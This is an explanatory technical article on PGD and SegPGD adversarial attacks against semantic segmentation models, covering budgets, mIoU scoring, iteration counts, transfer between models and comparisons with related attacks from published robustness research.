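# PGD and SegPGD attacks on segmentation models: strength on the source model and transfer to other models

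## What does it mean to attack a segmentation model?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars and medical image analysis rely on it. An adversarial attack on a segmentation model is a small change to an image, computed to make the model assign wrong classes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to compute such a change. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced SegPGD, a version of PGD made for segmentation. Both attacks need the gradients of a model that the attacker can inspect. Real attackers may not have this access to the model they want to fool, so researchers also test the altered images on other models. An attack that does very well on the first model may have little effect on the others.

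### The models and the datasets

A segmentation model has a backbone and a head. The backbone, usually a network first trained to classify whole images, turns the picture into coarser grids of numerical features. The head turns these features into a class for each pixel. Each part can largely be swapped independently, so a "PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone" and a "DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone" differ only in the head.

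The first of the four model families relevant here is the fully convolutional network (FCN). In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) took networks built to give one label per image and replaced their last layers with convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), so that they output a coarse grid of class scores. An FCN enlarges this grid to the size of the image and adds scores from earlier layers, which keep finer detail.

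In *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) observed that an FCN could mistake a boat on a river for a car because it made too little use of the surrounding scene. Their PSPNet averages the backbone's features over the whole image and within each cell of 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 grids, then uses these averages and the local features to label each pixel.

DeepLabV3, introduced in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017), widens the view differently. It leaves gaps between the weights of a filter so that the filter covers a larger area without extra parameters. The head runs several of these filters in parallel, each with a different gap size, and adds an average over the whole image.

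*SegFormer* (Xie, Wang et al., 2021) replaced the convolutional backbone with a Transformer, whose attention layers can relate distant parts of an image directly. The backbone produces features at four resolutions, and a light head merges them. In the largest version, the head holds at most 4% of the parameters.

Researchers still test attacks on the older designs. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked FCN, PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab.

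Most experiments use PASCAL VOC 2012 or Cityscapes. PASCAL VOC 2012 comes from an annual competition with five tasks, one of which was segmentation. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues) reviews the competition from 2008 to 2012. The dataset has 20 object classes and one background class, with 1,464 training, 1,449 validation and 1,456 test images. Researchers usually enlarge the training set to 10,582 images with extra annotations. Cityscapes consists of street scenes, mostly from German cities. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports that 5,000 of its images were finely labelled, which took more than an hour and a half per image. These are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The benchmark scores 19 classes.

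### One perturbation, many decisions

Write x for the clean image and x′ for the altered one, with all colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker may choose any x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression on the left is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single colour value in the image. The permitted images form the ε-ball around x, and ε is the perturbation budget. An adversarial image is an image in this ball that makes the model err where it would otherwise have been right. The usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, which allows every colour value in the image to rise or fall by up to 8 levels at once on the common scale of 256 brightness levels. Gu and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible to human vision. A sticker on a traffic sign falls outside this definition because it changes a few pixels a lot.

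An attack on a classifier has one label to change, so it either succeeds or fails. A segmentation model labels every pixel, and Gu and colleagues define the attacker's goal as making all of those labels wrong. Cityscapes images measure 2048 × 1024 pixels, according to *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024), so each has 2,097,152 labels. These labels are not fully independent. PSPNet, for example, computes its final features at one eighth of the input resolution, so a whole Cityscapes image would give it 256 × 128 = 32,768 positions. The attacker still has tens of thousands of decisions to change, and normally succeeds only partially.

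All these decisions share one perturbation. The attacker can make only one final change to each colour value, and that change affects the computation of many labels. In the FCN that Long and colleagues built on the VGG-16 classifier, each output position draws on a region 404 pixels wide, while neighbouring positions are only 32 pixels apart, so their regions overlap almost completely. In PSPNet and DeepLabV3, averages over the whole image let every pixel influence every label. Long and colleagues also note that when the training loss is a sum over positions, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those positions. This is convenient for training but makes an attack harder, because darkening a patch of kerb may push one pixel towards a wrong label while making the label beside it more secure, and the summed gradient gives only the net effect.

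Song and colleagues add that context can undo part of the damage. A model that has recognised a rider, for example, can use the rider to identify the motorcycle underneath, even if the attack has disturbed the motorcycle's pixels. They support this with example images in which PGD gives a different result once the background is removed. These examples make the mechanism plausible but don't measure how much it matters. The same dependence on context could presumably also spread errors. Still, a compromise that fools the model on nearly every pixel often exists. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows an image that MaskFormer, a Transformer-based segmentation model, segments accurately until a PGD attack makes it label every pixel "towel".

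### Source and target

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can compute gradients that show how its loss responds to a change in any colour value. PGD uses these gradients to improve the attack through repeated small updates to the image. The model that supplies the gradients is called the source model, or the surrogate in many papers. The attacker then tries the finished image on a different model, the target, without access to its gradients. If the image also lowers the target's accuracy, it has transferred.

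He and colleagues used PGD on DeepLabV3 to compute an adversarial image of a street scene, which the model then segmented very poorly. DeepLabV3+, a successor from the same family, segmented the same image far better. One image cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that an attack can be much less effective on a closely related model than on its source.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the target. Song and colleagues assume no information about the target model or its training data. Gu and colleagues tested transfer by training PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on the same dataset, computing adversarial images on PSPNet and trying them on DeepLabV3. Both models had a ResNet-50 backbone by default, so the source was much more similar to the target than an outside attacker could count on.

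### Measuring the damage

The standard score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, count the pixels that the model correctly assigns to it (true positives, TP), those it wrongly assigns to it (false positives, FP) and those of the class that it misses (false negatives, FN). Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

and mIoU is the average of this ratio over the classes, in percent. Cordts and colleagues take the counts over the whole test set before dividing, and leave out pixels that the annotators marked as void.

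An example image has ten pixels, eight of road and two of person. On the clean image, the model mislabels one road pixel as person. Attack A keeps that mistake and makes the model label both person pixels as road. Attack B leaves the person pixels correctly labelled and makes the model label three more road pixels as person.

| | Wrong pixels | IoU, road | IoU, person | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
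| Clean image | 1 of 10 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 2/3 = 66.7% | 77.1% |
| Attack A | 3 of 10 | 7/10 = 70.0% | 0/3 = 0% | 35.0% |
| Attack B | 4 of 10 | 4/8 = 50.0% | 2/6 = 33.3% | 41.7% |

Attack B makes more pixels wrong, but attack A lowers the mIoU further because it reduces the IoU of the person class to zero. That class covers a fifth of the image but counts for half of the score.

An attack can bring the mIoU on PASCAL VOC close to zero while leaving most pixels correctly labelled. Long and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the dataset's labelled pixels are background. If an attack made the model label every pixel as background, only about a quarter of the pixels would be wrong. The background class would have an IoU of about 75%, but the other 20 classes would fall to zero, so the mIoU would be 75/21, or about 3.6%.

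Pixel accuracy and mIoU can rank two models in opposite orders even without an attack. On a dataset of indoor scenes, Long and colleagues list an earlier method with 60.3% of pixels correct and an mIoU of 28.6%, against 60.0% and 29.2% for one of their own networks, though these gaps are small. Such reversals matter for SegPGD because Gu and colleagues use both measures. They track the share of wrong pixels, which they call MisRatio, to argue that the attack converges faster, and they report its final strength in mIoU.

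mIoU also penalizes small boundary errors only lightly. When Long and colleagues shrank the correct labels of PASCAL images by a factor of 8 and enlarged them again, the result still scored 96.4%. An attack that changes only the edges of large objects will therefore barely lower the score. A model can score above zero without using the image at all. Cordts and colleagues scored roughly 10% on Cityscapes by predicting the most frequent training label at each pixel position for every test image, so a model that scores below that under attack does worse than this fixed prediction.

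### Two scores, and three meanings of "stronger"

Two attacks on the same images can be compared using two mIoU scores for each. The source model's mIoU on the adversarial images measures the attack's white-box strength, and the target model's mIoU on those same adversarial images measures its transferability. A lower mIoU means a more successful attack in both cases.

The target's score under attack means little without its clean mIoU, the score on unaltered images. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 test set, FCN reached 62.2% and DeepLabV3 85.7%. If both scored 55% on a set of adversarial images, FCN would have lost about 7 points and DeepLabV3 about 31. When two attacks face the same target, the clean score doesn't affect which one ranks higher, but it shows whether either lowers the score by much. If a target scores 76% on clean images, 75% under one attack and 74% under the other, the second attack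 is stronger, but neither has transferred to any useful degree.

"Stronger" has three meanings in this literature. One is that the attack maximizes a better loss than its rival does. SegPGD, for example, re-weights the pixels in the loss, and it is stronger in this sense if that lowers the source model's mIoU further than PGD does with the same number of updates. Other attacks replace the output loss, which depends on the predicted labels, with a feature loss, which depends on activations inside the network.

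An attack can also run for more iterations. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on adversarial images from Cityscapes to make it resist attack. Its mIoU was 28.79% after 10 iterations of PGD but 3.95% after 100 iterations with the same loss and ε, so testing with only 10 iterations would have made the model seem moderately robust.

The attacker may also have a larger ε. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255 of it, so a larger ε can never make an ideal attacker do worse, on the source model or on any target. A lower mIoU at a larger ε therefore shows the effect of the extra distortion, but doesn't show which attack used its ε more effectively.

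At a fixed ε, the loss and the number of iterations could each affect whether the attack that is stronger on the source model is also stronger on other models. The two need to be tested separately, since comparing SegPGD with 100 iterations to PGD with 10 would confound them.

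## How is PGD run on a segmentation model?

PGD searches the ε-ball around an image for a version on which the source model's loss is as high as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it to train and test image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. The only change required for segmentation is that the loss covers every pixel instead of a single label.

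### The algorithm

The attacker needs an image x, its correct labels y, the source model f, and values for ε, α and T. The version that Gu and colleagues used in 2022 starts from a random point in the ε-ball,

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from −ε to +ε,

and then repeats one update T times:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

Each update begins with a forward pass, in which the model computes class probabilities for every pixel of the current image. For one pixel, the cross-entropy (CE) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The loss is the average over all H × W pixels:

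L = (1 / (H × W)) · Σᵢ CE(f(xₜ)ᵢ, yᵢ).

A backward pass then computes ∇L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one number for each colour value. Training uses the same kind of pass to adjust the model's weights, but PGD keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. It uses only the sign of each number in ∇L and moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, which falls as the loss rises.

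PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value because the maximum norm counts only the largest change, so changing a colour value with a tiny gradient uses no extra budget. For a small change δ to the image, the loss changes by roughly Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient for colour value j. If no δⱼ may be larger than α in size, this sum is greatest when every δⱼ has size α and the same sign as gⱼ. Because only the signs matter, the scale of the loss is irrelevant, as Gu and colleagues point out. Summing the loss over the pixels instead of averaging it would produce the same steps.

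A step can carry a colour value outside the ε-ball, or outside the range that an image can have. Clipping brings it back. If the clean value is x and the step has produced v, the new value is

min( 1, x + ε, max( 0, x − ε, v ) ).

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gave this rule for images on the 0–255 scale. Clipping the colour values one by one is the "projection" in PGD. It moves the image to the nearest permitted point because the budget limits each value separately.

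With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. In this example, α = 2/255, the random start adds 5, and the next three gradients are as follows.

| Step | Value before | Gradient | After the sign step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | +0.0004 | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 107 | +0.00002 | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | 108 | −0.0001 | 106 | 106 |

The second gradient is one-twentieth the size of the first, but the second step is the same length, and clipping then removes half of that step. By the third step, the rest of the image has also changed, and lowering the pixel value now increases the loss, so PGD lowers it. If the clean value had been 252, the upper limit would have been 255, the maximum pixel value, instead of 260.

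### One step, or no random start

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that PGD builds on. It starts from the clean image and moves every colour value by the whole budget ε: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) derived it from the hypothesis that neural networks behave almost linearly. If the loss were linear across the ε-ball, this step would maximise it, and further steps would not raise it.

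Segmentation models are far from linear at the usual perturbation budget. On PASCAL VOC, FGSM lowered the mIoU of Gu and colleagues' standard PSPNet from 76.64 to 36.76, while 10 steps of PGD with the same ε lowered it to 5.21. On Cityscapes, the mIoU was 43.76 after FGSM and 0.96 after PGD.

An earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), seems to contradict this. It found that one-step attacks did more damage than iterative ones on Cityscapes when ε was large. At ε = 32/255, FGSM left PSPNet with only 2.5% of its clean IoU. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a property of the dataset was responsible. However, the iterative attack in their main comparison pushed each pixel towards the class the model gave the lowest probability, not simply away from the correct one. Very large budgets may also favour FGSM. When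 Kurakin and colleagues attacked an image classifier, the iterative attack stopped improving at an ε of about 48/255, while FGSM kept degrading the image until even people could not recognize its content. Neither finding contradicts PGD's advantage at 8/255.

Kurakin and colleagues also introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which makes the same updates as PGD but starts from the clean image. Papers do not always distinguish the two methods by name. For example, Arnab and colleagues describe their iterative attack as equivalent to PGD, although it has no random start.

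A random start lets the attacker run PGD several times on one image and keep the best result. When Mądry and colleagues ran 40-step PGD on a defended classifier of handwritten digits, its accuracy was 93.2% after one start and 90.4% after 20. The start probably matters less for an undefended segmentation model. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) reports 5.4 mIoU for a standard PSPNet after six steps of BIM, which has no random start. Gu and colleagues measured a similar 5.21 after ten steps of PGD, but they tested a different copy of the model, so the comparison is rough.

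### Settings that change the result

Two step sizes are common. Mądry and colleagues used α = 2/255 with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images for classification. For segmentation, Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues used α = 0.01 with ε = 0.03. On the 0–255 scale, these are 2.55 and 7.65, so the step α is about a quarter larger than in the CIFAR-10 setting and the budget ε is slightly smaller, although Gu and colleagues write "0.03 = 8/255".

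This difference should matter little over 100 steps, but it can matter over three. Starting from the clean image, a colour value reaches the edge of the ε-ball in three steps of 0.01 but needs four steps of 2/255. A three-step run at 2/255 can therefore move a value at most three quarters of the way to the edge. With a random start, a value may have to cross the whole ball, which takes six steps at the larger α and eight at the smaller. Kurakin and colleagues considered this when choosing the length of their BIM runs. They moved each value by 1/255 per step and took 10 steps at ε = 8/255, enough to reach the edge while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

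The choice of labels in the loss also matters. PGD normally uses the correct labels, which an outside attacker may not have. The attacker can use the model's own predictions on the clean image instead, but where a prediction is wrong, the attack pushes the pixel away from a wrong label and may push it to the right one. In the least-likely-class version, the attacker picks the label to which the model gives the lowest probability and subtracts the sign step to reduce the loss for that label. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this version to make a classifier produce more interesting mistakes than confusing two breeds of sled dog. It is harder than PGD's task because the pixel has to reach one particular class, even though any wrong class would lower the IoU of the correct one.

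The loss formula above sums over all H × W pixels, but void pixels have no correct label, so an implementation has to leave them out. The sum can be divided by the number of labelled pixels or by the number of all pixels, since the scale of the loss doesn't affect PGD's steps. An attacker who uses predicted labels can easily include void pixels by accident, because the model predicts a class for them too. Part of the perturbation then goes into changing predictions at pixels that the mIoU doesn't count.

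Image size has a much larger effect. Arnab and colleagues attacked DeepLab v2, a predecessor of DeepLabV3, with full-size images and left it with 15.5% of its clean IoU. When they shrank the same adversarial images to half size, the model kept 96.9%. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect for a PSPNet, which scored 2.17 mIoU on adversarial images at full size, 56.11 at three quarters and 64.0 at half. If a system resizes images before segmenting them, the attacker has to include the resizing in f and compute the gradient through it. Otherwise the test will make the system look far more robust than it is.

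Cropping can cause a similar mismatch. Cityscapes images are so large that Arnab and colleagues halved their width and height to fit some models into memory. An attacker could instead cut each image into pieces and attack them separately, but PSPNet and DeepLabV3 would then average over each piece instead of the whole image. The combined perturbation may therefore be less effective on the full image.

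Rounding pixel values to save an attacked image matters only for very small budgets. PGD produces decimal values, while an ordinary image file stores whole levels from 0 to 255. Arnab and colleagues found that even a budget of a quarter of one level lowered every model's IoU by at least 9% of its original value. Saving such an image would usually erase the attack, because the values would round back to the originals. With a budget of 8/255, PGD can change each value by up to eight levels, and rounding shifts it by at most half a level.

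### Why ten steps are not enough

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so keeping T small saves computation. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defended classifier was 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20, so using fewer steps weakened the attack only modestly. Xu and colleagues reported a similar pattern for segmentation models trained with DDCAT, a defence that uses adversarial images from three-step BIM and, during training only, sends easily flipped pixels through a separate branch of the network. On VOC, their defended PSPNet scored 33.8 mIoU after six steps of BIM. They wrote that using 10 or 20 steps changed the result by no more than 2.5%, and took this as a sign that the attack had converged.

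In 2022, Gu and colleagues downloaded the DDCAT models and attacked them for more steps, with the same ε and α. They did the same with standard PSPNets and with PSPNets they had adversarially trained on 3-step or 7-step PGD. The table gives the mIoU after each number of steps.

| PSPNet | Clean | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard | 76.64 | 5.21 | 4.09 | 3.64 | 3.37 |
| VOC, DDCAT | 75.89 | 28.46 | 19.03 | 14.30 | 10.51 |
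| VOC, 3-step PGD training | 74.51 | 20.04 | 17.34 | 15.84 | 13.89 |
| VOC, 7-step PGD training | 74.99 | 21.79 | 19.39 | 17.99 | 16.97 |
| Cityscapes, standard | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Cityscapes, DDCAT | 71.86 | 24.40 | 20.90 | 17.93 | 12.97 |
| Cityscapes, 3-step PGD training | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.30 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| Cityscapes, 7-step PGD training | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.80 |

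Ten steps do nearly all the damage on the standard models, but not on the defended ones. DDCAT on VOC loses more than 9 points between the 10th and 20th steps, ending at 10.51, whereas Xu and colleagues saw almost no change. They averaged over several trained copies and used no random start, but neither difference seems likely to have hidden a drop this large. Their finding was already somewhat doubtful because their score had fallen from 47.9 to 33.8 between the fourth and sixth steps. After two steps it was still 75.6, barely below the clean 76.0, but two steps of 0.01 can use at most two thirds of the budget.

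A short run can also rank the defences in the wrong order. On Cityscapes, the model trained on 3-step PGD looks like the most robust of the three defended models after 10 steps but is by far the least robust after 100. On VOC, DDCAT ranks first after 10 steps and last from 40 steps onwards. These gaps are too large to come from the random start. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues report 10.84 instead of 10.51 for DDCAT after 100 steps, which suggests that repeated runs differ by a few tenths of a point.

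A short PGD run can seriously overstate robustness, and even 100 steps may not be enough. The Cityscapes model trained on 3-step PGD lost more than half of its remaining mIoU between steps 40 and 100, with no sign of levelling off. A model's score under PGD is an upper limit on its score under the best possible attack within the same budget. These points apply only to the source model, because extra steps can make the images less effective on other models, as Gu and colleagues found in 2021.

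A flat curve is better evidence, but not proof. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher ones. But they were studying classifiers, where a higher loss means a lower probability for the one correct label. In segmentation, the average loss can keep rising because pixels that are already wrong become more wrong, which doesn't change the mIoU. Gu and colleagues attribute PGD's slow progress to these pixels, and SegPGD gives them less weight.

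## What does SegPGD change, and what does it gain?

SegPGD keeps PGD's random start, sign step and clipping, and changes only the loss. The new loss gives less weight to pixels the model already mislabels and more to pixels it still labels correctly. Gu and colleagues designed SegPGD to need fewer iterations than PGD, because long runs add a lot of computation to both testing and adversarial training.

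### Why wrong pixels dominate the gradient

For every pixel, a segmentation model computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zₖ is the logit for class k and pₖ its probability, the gradient of the pixel's cross-entropy at the logits is

∂CE/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1 for the correct class, and pₖ for every other class.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a pixel's logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 everywhere else. With only two classes, both entries have size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.05 has entries of size 0.95, which is 95 times the 0.01 of a confidently and correctly classified pixel with p = 0.99. This two-class example is an illustration and doesn't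 come from Gu and colleagues.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) derives bounds on a pixel's loss gradient for any number of classes K. If p is the predicted probability of the correct class, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits lies between K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² and (1 − p)² + (1 − p). Both bounds rise as p falls. The upper bound never exceeds 2, so a misclassified pixel's contribution to the gradient levels off even though its loss can grow without limit. The lower bound keeps that contribution from vanishing.

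PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The backward pass computes it by multiplying each pixel's logit gradient by the network's Jacobian, which describes how strongly each logit responds to each colour value. A misclassified pixel whose logits barely respond to the image contributes little, despite its logit gradient of 0.95. The factor of 95 is therefore only a rough guide, and the actual imbalance differs from image to image.

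The sign step makes the imbalance worse. Suppose raising one colour value would make the wrong pixel more wrong and the secure pixel more secure, and the Jacobian entries are equally large. The wrong pixel contributes +0.95 to the gradient and the secure pixel contributes −0.01. PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so it raises the value by the full α, and the secure pixel becomes harder to fool. It would take more than 95 such secure pixels to reverse the step.

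Misclassified pixels can dominate the gradient from the first step of the attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that a standard PSPNet labels about 92% of the pixels in clean VOC images correctly. If the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.99 at each of those pixels and 0.05 at the other 8%, the misclassified pixels would outweigh the rest in the gradient by about eight to one.

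### The loss and its schedule

At each step, SegPGD sorts the pixels into R, those that the model labels correctly in the current image, and F, those that it labels wrongly. The loss is

L = (1 / (H × W)) · [ (1 − λ) · Σ CEᵢ over R + λ · Σ CEᵢ over F ].

The forward pass produces the predictions anyway, so the sorting costs almost nothing. At λ = 0.5 the two groups have equal weight, and the steps are exactly those of PGD because halving a loss doesn't change the signs of its gradient. At λ = 0 the wrong pixels drop out completely. SegPGD starts at 0 and moves towards 0.5 over its T iterations:

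λ(t) = (t − 1) / (2T), for t = 1, 2, …, T.

With T = 20, λ is 0 at step 1, 0.25 at step 11 and 0.475 at step 20. The last two columns of the table apply these weights to the two-class example. They compare the gradient contribution of a wrong pixel with p = 0.05 to that of a secure pixel with p = 0.99 and a less secure one with p = 0.6, again assuming equal Jacobian entries.

| | λ | Weight on correct pixels | Weight on wrong pixels | Pull against p = 0.99 | Pull against p = 0.6 |
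|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD, step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, step 2 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 2.4 times | 0.06 times |
| SegPGD, step 11 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 32 times | 0.8 times |
| SegPGD, step 20 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 86 times | 2.1 times |
| PGD, every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95 times | 2.4 times |

By the second step, the wrong pixel again outweighs the very secure one, so SegPGD mostly helps with pixels already fairly close to changing class. Halfway through the run, a wrong pixel has slightly less influence on the attack than a pixel at p = 0.6, whereas under PGD it has more than twice as much.

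The attacker has to fix the number of steps, T, in advance because λ depends on it. At step 10, λ is 0.45 in a 10-step run but only 0.045 in a 100-step run. Stopping a 100-step SegPGD run after 10 steps therefore gives a different image from a 10-step run, whereas with PGD the two images would be the same.

The weights also jump when a pixel's classification changes from correct to incorrect. At step 1, a pixel that the model barely classifies correctly has full weight, while one that it barely misclassifies has none. CosPGD, a later attack, instead uses a weight that changes smoothly with the prediction.

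Gu and colleagues tried two alternatives to the linear schedule, a logarithmic one, λ(t) = ½ · log₂(1 + (t − 1)/T), and an exponential one, λ(t) = ½ · (2^((t − 1)/T) − 1). They found all three about equally effective and kept the linear one for its simplicity. The test was not demanding, because the three schedules are so similar. At step 11 of 20, the alternatives give λ = 0.29 and λ = 0.21 instead of 0.25, and neither differs from the linear schedule by more than about 0.04 at any step. A fixed λ below 0.5 did not always improve on PGD, which they attribute to the risk that fooled pixels are classified correctly again.

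### Can the attack ignore wrong pixels altogether?

Gu and colleagues chose not to keep λ at 0 throughout, which would remove wrong pixels from the loss, because the attack would then do nothing to keep those pixels wrong. All pixels share one perturbation, so a step chosen to fool the model on a patch of pavement may undo the error on the car beside it. The car's pixels then return to the loss, the next steps attack them again, and the attack can go back and forth without making progress. Raising λ over the course of the attack is meant to prevent this. It lets the attack concentrate on correct pixels early, when few are wrong, and puts more weight on keeping pixels wrong later, when most already are.

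Croce and colleagues describe the same danger of oscillation, yet they obtained good results with λ = 0, which excludes wrong pixels at every step. They ran this attack and SegPGD for 300 iterations each on six models, with three budgets per model. The attack with λ = 0 left the lower mIoU in 15 of the 18 cases. On a PSPNet trained with DDCAT, for example, it left an mIoU of 0.0 at a budget of 8/255, against 1.3 for SegPGD. SegPGD left the lower mIoU in the other three cases, all on adversarially trained models at a budget of 4/255, the smallest they used on those models.

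This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because the two attacks also used different optimizers. Croce and colleagues ran their own attack with an adaptive step size and a budget that starts at twice ε and shrinks to ε. They had to re-implement SegPGD, and ran it with plain PGD steps. Halmosi and colleagues later used the same improved optimizer for both losses. They attacked DeepLabV3 models on Cityscapes and averaged the mIoU of individual images, whereas mIoU is usually computed over the whole dataset.

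| DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes | λ = 0 throughout | SegPGD's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| DDCAT | 1.03 | 2.81 |
| Trained on PGD images only | 18.13 | 17.74 |
| Trained on SegPGD images only | 26.23 | 25.48 |

The paper's supplement lists some of these figures under the names of other attacks. The figures here come from the main table, which, unlike the supplement, agrees with the paper's text.

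Ignoring misclassified pixels works slightly better on the two models with little robustness and slightly worse on the two more robust ones. This fits a conjecture by Croce and colleagues that, on a weak model or with a large budget, the attack pushes pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely return, so it can safely ignore them. Under the same conjecture, many fooled pixels on a robust model with a small budget stay close to the boundary, so the attack has to keep working on them. The recovery problem that Gu and colleagues describe is therefore plausible, but it seems to matter mainly on more robust models, where the difference is still less than a point.

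### DAG and MLAttack

The idea of attacking only the pixels that are still correct is older than SegPGD. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, used it in Dense Adversary Generation, or DAG. For each image, DAG first shuffles the list of classes at random so that no class keeps its place. This gives every pixel a particular wrong class to aim for, such as "train" for every pixel of a dog. At each iteration, DAG then

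1. finds the pixels that the model still labels correctly,
2. computes, for these pixels only, the gradient that raises the logit of the assigned wrong class and lowers that of the correct class,
3. scales the summed gradient so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and adds it to the image.

It stops when no pixel is correct any more, or after 200 iterations.

DAG in effect uses λ = 0, but its loss also differs from SegPGD's. It is a difference between two logits, so every correct pixel produces a gradient of the same size at the logits. Under cross-entropy, the gradient from a correct pixel at p = 0.6 is 40 times as large as the gradient from one at p = 0.99, and SegPGD's weights don't correct this second imbalance because both pixels belong to R. DAG also has no bound ε. Its 200 steps could in principle change a pixel by as much as 100 brightness levels, although the largest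 change in the example that Xie and colleagues show is below 10.

On 736 VOC images, DAG lowered the mIoU of an FCN from 65.49 to 4.09. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the values of the same perturbations, the FCN still scored 65.47, so the damage comes from the perturbation's pattern rather than its size.

*MLAttack* (Gupta and Rahtu, 2019) combines losses from several layers of the network. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues report that SegPGD was more effective than both DAG and MLAttack. They give the results as curves without exact scores, and the three attacks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much SegPGD's schedule contributes.

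DAG's rank also depends heavily on the model and on how the tester imposes a budget. Halmosi and colleagues ran DAG without a budget and then scaled the finished perturbation down to 8/255, which puts it at a disadvantage against attacks that stay within the budget throughout. On their standard DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, the better of two DAG settings still lowered the score to 1.04, further than SegPGD's loss did. On the DDCAT model, DAG lowered it to 20.80, compared with 2.81 for SegPGD's loss, and it did no damage to the models trained only on adversarial images.

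### The convergence argument

Gu and colleagues present a "convergence analysis" to explain why SegPGD should beat PGD after the same number of steps. They measure progress by the MisRatio, the share of pixels the model misclassifies.

The argument starts with the first step, where λ = 0 and SegPGD uses only the gradient from correctly classified pixels. Pixels that the model gets wrong without any attack will mostly stay wrong, because a small perturbation rarely corrects them. PGD uses part of its step on these pixels, so SegPGD should fool more of the remaining ones and have a higher MisRatio after one step. SegPGD should stay ahead in later steps because it still gives correct pixels more weight, until it weights both groups almost equally.

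The first half of this argument is sound. If the loss were linear over one step, no other step of the same size would raise the total loss of the correctly classified pixels more. But a higher total doesn't guarantee more misclassified pixels. One step may raise the loss slightly on thousands of pixels without changing any of their predicted labels, while another that raises the total less might change the predictions for a few hundred.

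The second half of the argument is weaker. After one step the two attacks are at different images with different gradients, so the attack that is ahead then may not be ahead 20 steps later. Gu and colleagues don't show that SegPGD converges, and they don't derive a convergence rate or a bound on the final MisRatio. They also argue that an attack with λ = 0 ends up worse than SegPGD even though it takes the same first step, so an advantage at the first step can't be enough to establish the final result. Support for the claim comes from their measured curves, in which SegPGD misclassifies more pixels than PGD as the iterations go on. The curves are good evidence for the models they tested, but the analysis explains them informally and doesn't prove the claim.

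### How much lower is the mIoU?

The simplest test of the loss uses a single step, because there are no later steps in which a fooled pixel could return to its correct class. Gu and colleagues call this version SegFGSM. On VOC, it lowered the mIoU of a standard PSPNet from 76.64 to 30.80, compared with 36.76 for FGSM with the same budget. This gain of about 6 points requires almost no extra computation.

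The paper's text mistakenly gives λ = 1 for SegFGSM, which would leave only the misclassified pixels in the loss, the opposite of what the attack is meant to do. The schedule in the paper's algorithm gives λ = 0 for T = 1 and t = 1, which is the right value for re-implementing the one-step attack.

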